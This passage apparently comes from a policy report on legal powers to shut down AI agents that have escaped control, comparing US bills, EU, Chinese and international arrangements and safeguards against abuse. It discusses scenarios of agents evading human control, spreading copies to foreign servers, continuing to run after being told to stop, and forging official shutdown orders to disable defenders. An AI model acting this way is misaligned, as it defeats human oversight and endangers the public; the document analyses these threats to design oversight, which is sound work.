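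Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its session ends on 3 January 2027. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass in time. Lieu has been in a stronger position since 18 November, when House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post. Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but they will still face a Republican president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also describes several rival proposals, including one to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

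### Two other bills on reporting and emergency orders

Officials need to know that something has gone wrong before they can order a shutdown. Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers of models designated by the Commerce Department to report incidents within seven days, and sooner if serious harm is imminent or under way. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most urgent reports within 48 hours. Developers would have to report attempts to evade human control, thefts of weights and even near misses, where only luck prevented an incident. The maximum fine would be $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

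The bill would handle tests better than the Kill Switch Act. It exempts some behaviour that a test deliberately provokes, but not dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report its agents in July if the department had designated their models. The bill also stops prosecutors and regulators from using a report against the company that filed it. This should make companies more candid, though punishing them would require other evidence.

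LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows the bill in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in summer 2026, with one sponsor. It does not seem to have advanced since. According to Lau and colleagues, a business leaders' group was still calling for mandatory incident reporting in November.

Some existing reporting deadlines are much shorter. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that California requires notice within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that New York's law allows 72 hours. The EU's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the number of copies doubled every six hours, it would grow sixteenfold within even the shortest of these deadlines, so the reports would help investigation more than containment.

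The FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers to the commerce secretary instead of the homeland security secretary. It covers development and internal use as well as released products, so an order could apply to a test like OpenAI's. To issue one, the secretary would have to determine that a catastrophic risk is imminent, meaning that a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The damage at Hugging Face was far below that level, and officials might have struggled to show that worse was about to happen.

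Its procedure has much stronger safeguards than that of the Kill Switch Act, which sets no expiry date for orders and doesn't require them to be published. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without warning the company if there was no time. That order would lapse within 45 days, and the secretary could not issue another on the same facts. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new written finding based on current facts. The secretary would have to state in advance what would end the order, notify Congress within three days and publish final orders, with redactions where necessary.

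Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act in November and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, so these details could change.

### Emergency powers in the United States, the EU and China

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 already gives American presidents broad power over communications. The president can close or take over radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency, but can do the same to wired networks only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Congress added the wired provision in January 1942, decades before the internet, and it is unclear whether that provision would cover a data centre or justify cutting off an AI agent that no country controls.

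A 2010 Senate bill sought to modernize the law by letting the president order emergency measures to protect critical computer networks. Opponents called it an "internet kill switch". After Egypt's government cut off the internet during protests in January 2011, the sponsors introduced a version that expressly denied the president any authority to shut the internet down. Neither version became law. A bill that names a company's AI system is easier to defend than one that could affect the whole internet, but its sponsors can expect the same suspicion.

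Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can tell the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine. But these rules govern products on the market. A recall does not stop a copy on a stolen machine, and the Act generally leaves out research and testing before a model goes on sale.

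China has added AI to the emergency system it already uses for floods and epidemics. Its Emergency Response Law sets out four phases, in which officials prevent and prepare for emergencies, watch for early signs, respond, and rebuild. Zhang and colleagues explain that a standards committee has applied these phases to generative AI in a guide with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guide recommends automatic real-time monitoring of what users type and what models answer. In February 2025 a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

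The Chinese framework's main strength is that it covers the whole response, including recovery, which the American bills barely mention. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's current AI rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security failures, not catastrophes. The guide also tells companies what to do but gives no one new power to stop an agent. The power to do so comes from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, which lets the State Council, China's cabinet, approve temporary restrictions on communications in a particular region.

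| Power | Who decides | What permits it | What it can stop | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 706 (US) | President | For wired networks, a proclaimed war or threat of war | Communications facilities | At most six months after the war or threat |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | Homeland security secretary | One of four kinds of incident, outside testing | A company's own AI system, or some accounts | No set date |
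| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, release or internal use | After 45 days, or 90 if final; renewable |
| AI Act (EU) | European Commission | Broken duties or serious systemic risk | A model's availability in the EU | No set date |
| Cybersecurity Law (China) | State Council | National security, public order or a major incident | Communications in one region | "Temporary", with no set date |

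None of these powers is designed for a copy that has left its developer's control. Officials would have to use section 706 or the Chinese law against the networks around the copy, or persuade the owner of the machine running it to act.

### Copies on foreign machines

A government normally needs another country's consent before its officials may search or change a computer there, and formal requests are slow. In 2013 a panel advising President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for evidence. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to keep a contact point open at all hours, which helps with urgent requests to preserve data. But the treaty does not oblige a member to shut down a server, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it.

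Companies can often act where governments can't. An American cloud provider can suspend a server in its Irish data centre under its contract with the customer. This is fast, but it allows a decision made in Washington to take effect in Dublin without Irish officials having any say. The June order affected foreign customers in the same way.

Some lawyers argue that a state may break its duties to another state to prevent a grave and imminent danger if it has no other way to do so. This plea of necessity might justify shutting down an agent that was attacking hospitals from a server in a country whose government did not answer. It is a weak basis for routine shutdowns because the acting state decides for itself whether the danger is great enough, at least until a court or another government objects.

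Consent in advance would be better, and the United States already has it for some searches at sea. Its agreements with Liberia and Panama, where many of the world's merchant ships are registered, cover boarding ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. If the country of registration does not answer a request within two hours, the United States may treat the silence as permission. A similar agreement for AI could let a foreign team isolate a server after two hours of silence, but not read or delete its files. If the number of copies doubled every six hours, it would grow by about 26 percent during the wait.

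China is unlikely to sign such an agreement with the United States, so the two countries would have to ask each other for help. Axios reported that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on advanced AI. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had asked for something very similar. Such a channel would let US officials warn Chinese officials that an attack came from an agent nobody controlled and tell them which machines to look at.

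Each side would still have to decide whether to believe the other. A government that admits losing control of an agent reveals a weakness, and one that receives a request to close a data centre may suspect a trick to slow its AI industry. Messages sent through the channel would be more credible if the two governments agreed beforehand what evidence to include, such as network addresses and fingerprints of the weights.

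### The proposal to sabotage foreign AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang go much further in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that no major power would let a rival gain overwhelming superiority through AI, or let it risk losing control of a very powerful system, so a threatened state would sabotage the rival's AI project. It could start with spying, then secretly interfere with training runs, attack power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. They call the resulting stalemate "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

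The best argument for this approach is that large AI projects are vulnerable with or without a doctrine. They need enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity, and a rival that feels threatened may attack them. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want states to clarify the steps of escalation, build data centres away from cities and allow more inspection, so that a dispute is less likely to turn into a war.

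The main criticism is that sabotage lacks what makes nuclear deterrence fairly stable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and a country can retaliate after suffering one. Sabotage has to come before the dangerous system is finished, when outsiders may not know how close it is, so they could attack too early and start a needless conflict, or attack too late to stop it. Damage to one data centre may also delay a project by only a few months, and the victim would then have good reason to hide its next one.

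Sabotage such as bombing a data centre could stop the agents inside it but not copies elsewhere, and it might destroy the logs and kill the staff that responders need to find those copies. Covert sabotage would also look much like an attack by an uncontrolled agent. The victim could waste the first days of a crisis looking for an AI when a government was responsible, or wrongly blame a government for an AI's attack.

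### What governments do with the power to disconnect people

Internet shutdowns provide the best evidence of how officials use this kind of authority. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, up from 283 in 39 countries in 2023. Myanmar, India, Pakistan and Russia accounted for about 70 percent of the 2024 total. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 103 shutdowns, followed by protests, with 74. Some governments cut connections to stop students from cheating in exams.

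A shutdown of a few hours in one district adds as much to the count as one of several months across a province, and nobody records the occasions when officials could have cut access but chose not to. We therefore cannot use the count to estimate how likely a particular government is to abuse a power over AI. It does show that governments with the power to cut access use it for many purposes besides emergencies.

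Democracies also shut down communications. In August 2011 the San Francisco area's transit agency turned off mobile phone service in some of its stations to disrupt a planned protest. California later required a court order for most such interruptions.

Officials in India prolonged internet restrictions despite rules that look strict on paper. The national government cut off communications in Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019. In January 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the authorities could not suspend the internet indefinitely and had to publish their orders. The government later limited each order to 15 days, but officials in the region kept issuing new ones, and people there did not get high-speed mobile internet back until February 2021. That year a parliamentary committee found that the national ministries responsible kept no records of shutdowns across the country.

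### How someone could abuse a switch for AI

The easiest way to abuse the power would be to interpret "unsanctioned" too broadly. Under the Kill Switch Act, a loss-of-control scenario includes any goal that the developer or operator did not intend. A customer service agent that gives unauthorised discounts could meet that definition. The proportionality requirement should prevent a full shutdown in such a case, but a company would have to obey the order before contesting it. China's rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so officials there could treat a model that discusses forbidden subjects as a security problem.

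The bill also lets an order suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the secretary considers likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. After a genuine incident, a secretary could try to use this clause against a critic who was not involved. A court would probably find that disproportionate, but the company would have to choose to go to court for one customer.

Open-weight models are an especially tempting target. A government could declare every copy of a foreign model unsanctioned, which would please domestic companies that sell access to their own models. It might be able to cite a real danger, since anyone can remove such a model's safeguards. But a ban would also hurt defenders such as Hugging Face, which relied on a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the July attack.

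Searching for copies can turn into general surveillance, because the prompts and files that investigators would read often contain people's medical questions, business plans and private letters. Once a government collects such material to find AI agents, other agencies will want it for other purposes. The benefit may also be smaller than officials expect. The US National Security Agency once collected records of most Americans' phone calls to find terrorists. In 2014 a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

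An attacker could also take control of the shutdown system or forge a shutdown order. In 2021, hackers used stolen police email accounts to send fake emergency requests to Apple and Meta, and both companies handed over customers' data. This worked because companies answer emergency requests quickly and without a court order. An AI agent that could forge a convincing message from the Department of Homeland Security might trick operators into shutting down the systems that defenders were using against it.

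### Testing the safeguards against the need for speed

Requiring advance approval of an order would make many of these abuses harder, but each approval takes time. The table shows how much an outbreak would grow during some plausible delays if copies doubled every six hours and nobody removed any.

| Step before acting | Assumed delay | Growth in the number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| A second official's approval | 30 minutes | 6% |
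| An urgent hearing before a judge | 12 hours | 4-fold |
| Notice to the company and time to reply | 3 days | About 4,000-fold |

Requiring a second approval adds little delay, but a hearing can take too long unless responders have already quarantined the agents. A sensible law would let two officials jointly order a reversible pause and require a judge's approval to extend it beyond a day or two. Deletion should also require the judge's approval first, unless a copy is spreading and nobody can pause it.

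Requiring two approvals can delay a shutdown, because one official may be asleep or unreachable. Suppose that each official has a 95 percent chance of responding in time and that an attacker has a 1 percent chance of deceiving or corrupting each one. If these chances are independent, requiring both officials instead of one lowers the chance of a timely response from 95 percent to about 90 percent, and lowers the attacker's chance of obtaining the needed approvals from 1 percent to 0.01 percent.

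| Rule | Chance that a justified order goes through | Chance that an attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 95% | 1% |
| Both of two must agree | 90% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three must agree | 99.3% | 0.03% |

The last rule is better than a single decision-maker on both counts. But it assumes the three officials decide independently, which they won't if they all answer to a president who wants the order. At least one should come from outside the administration, such as a judge on call or a member of a standing technical board. Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act requires this, since both only require the secretary to consult others.

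A narrow legal trigger for shutdowns doesn't slow the response to a crisis, but Congress has to choose its wording well in advance. A law that requires deaths or damage is hard to stretch but makes officials wait too long, while a law that covers any unintended goal lets them act early but invites abuse. A better trigger might be an observable event that does not depend on harm, such as weights leaving a developer's servers without permission or an agent continuing to run after its operator orders it to stop. RAND's researchers found in 2025 that nobody had agreed on such thresholds.

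India's experience shows that an expiry date alone does little, because officials can renew an order by repeating it. An American president also has to renew a national emergency every year, yet presidents were still renewing the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 more than 45 years later. The FRONTIER Act's requirement of a new finding based on current facts is better, but the same secretary would make that finding. Requiring a court to approve any renewal after the first would be stronger.

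Review after the event does not slow the response, so there is little reason to leave it out, but it may come too late to help. The June order lasted 18 days, and a court could easily take longer to decide a case. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, as the Supreme Court did when it upheld the removal of Japanese Americans. Review would work better if the reviewers had their own technical staff and could see the secret evidence.

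Compensating bystanders from the agency's budget would make officials consider the costs a shutdown imposes on other people. In the earlier example of a cloud region, a shutdown was worthwhile only when the chance of a real threat exceeded 67 percent, but an agency that counted just a tenth of the cost would act at about 7 percent. Having to pay compensation might, however, make an agency short of money hesitate when it should act. The developer of a misbehaving agent should receive nothing, because taxpayers would then be rewarding carelessness. Section 706 provides for just compensation when the president takes over a network, but neither AI bill compensates anyone for a mistaken order.

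Public logs would let outsiders check whether a government treats some companies more harshly than others. Each entry could give the date, the target, the legal basis and the result, with sensitive details held back for a fixed period. The public learned of the June order because Anthropic announced it. A smaller company might have kept quiet to avoid annoying the department that decides on its licences.

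Of these safeguards, only rehearsals make a response faster. Companies can use them to practise recognising a genuine order, confirming it through a separate channel and restarting systems afterwards. But people can mistake a drill for a real emergency. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency did so during a missile drill and sent a warning to phones across the state. The agency had no cancellation message ready and took 38 minutes to send a correction. It then began requiring two people to approve an alert. A rehearsal for AI shutdowns should use separate controls that cannot reach working systems and include at least one forged order to test whether anyone obeys it.
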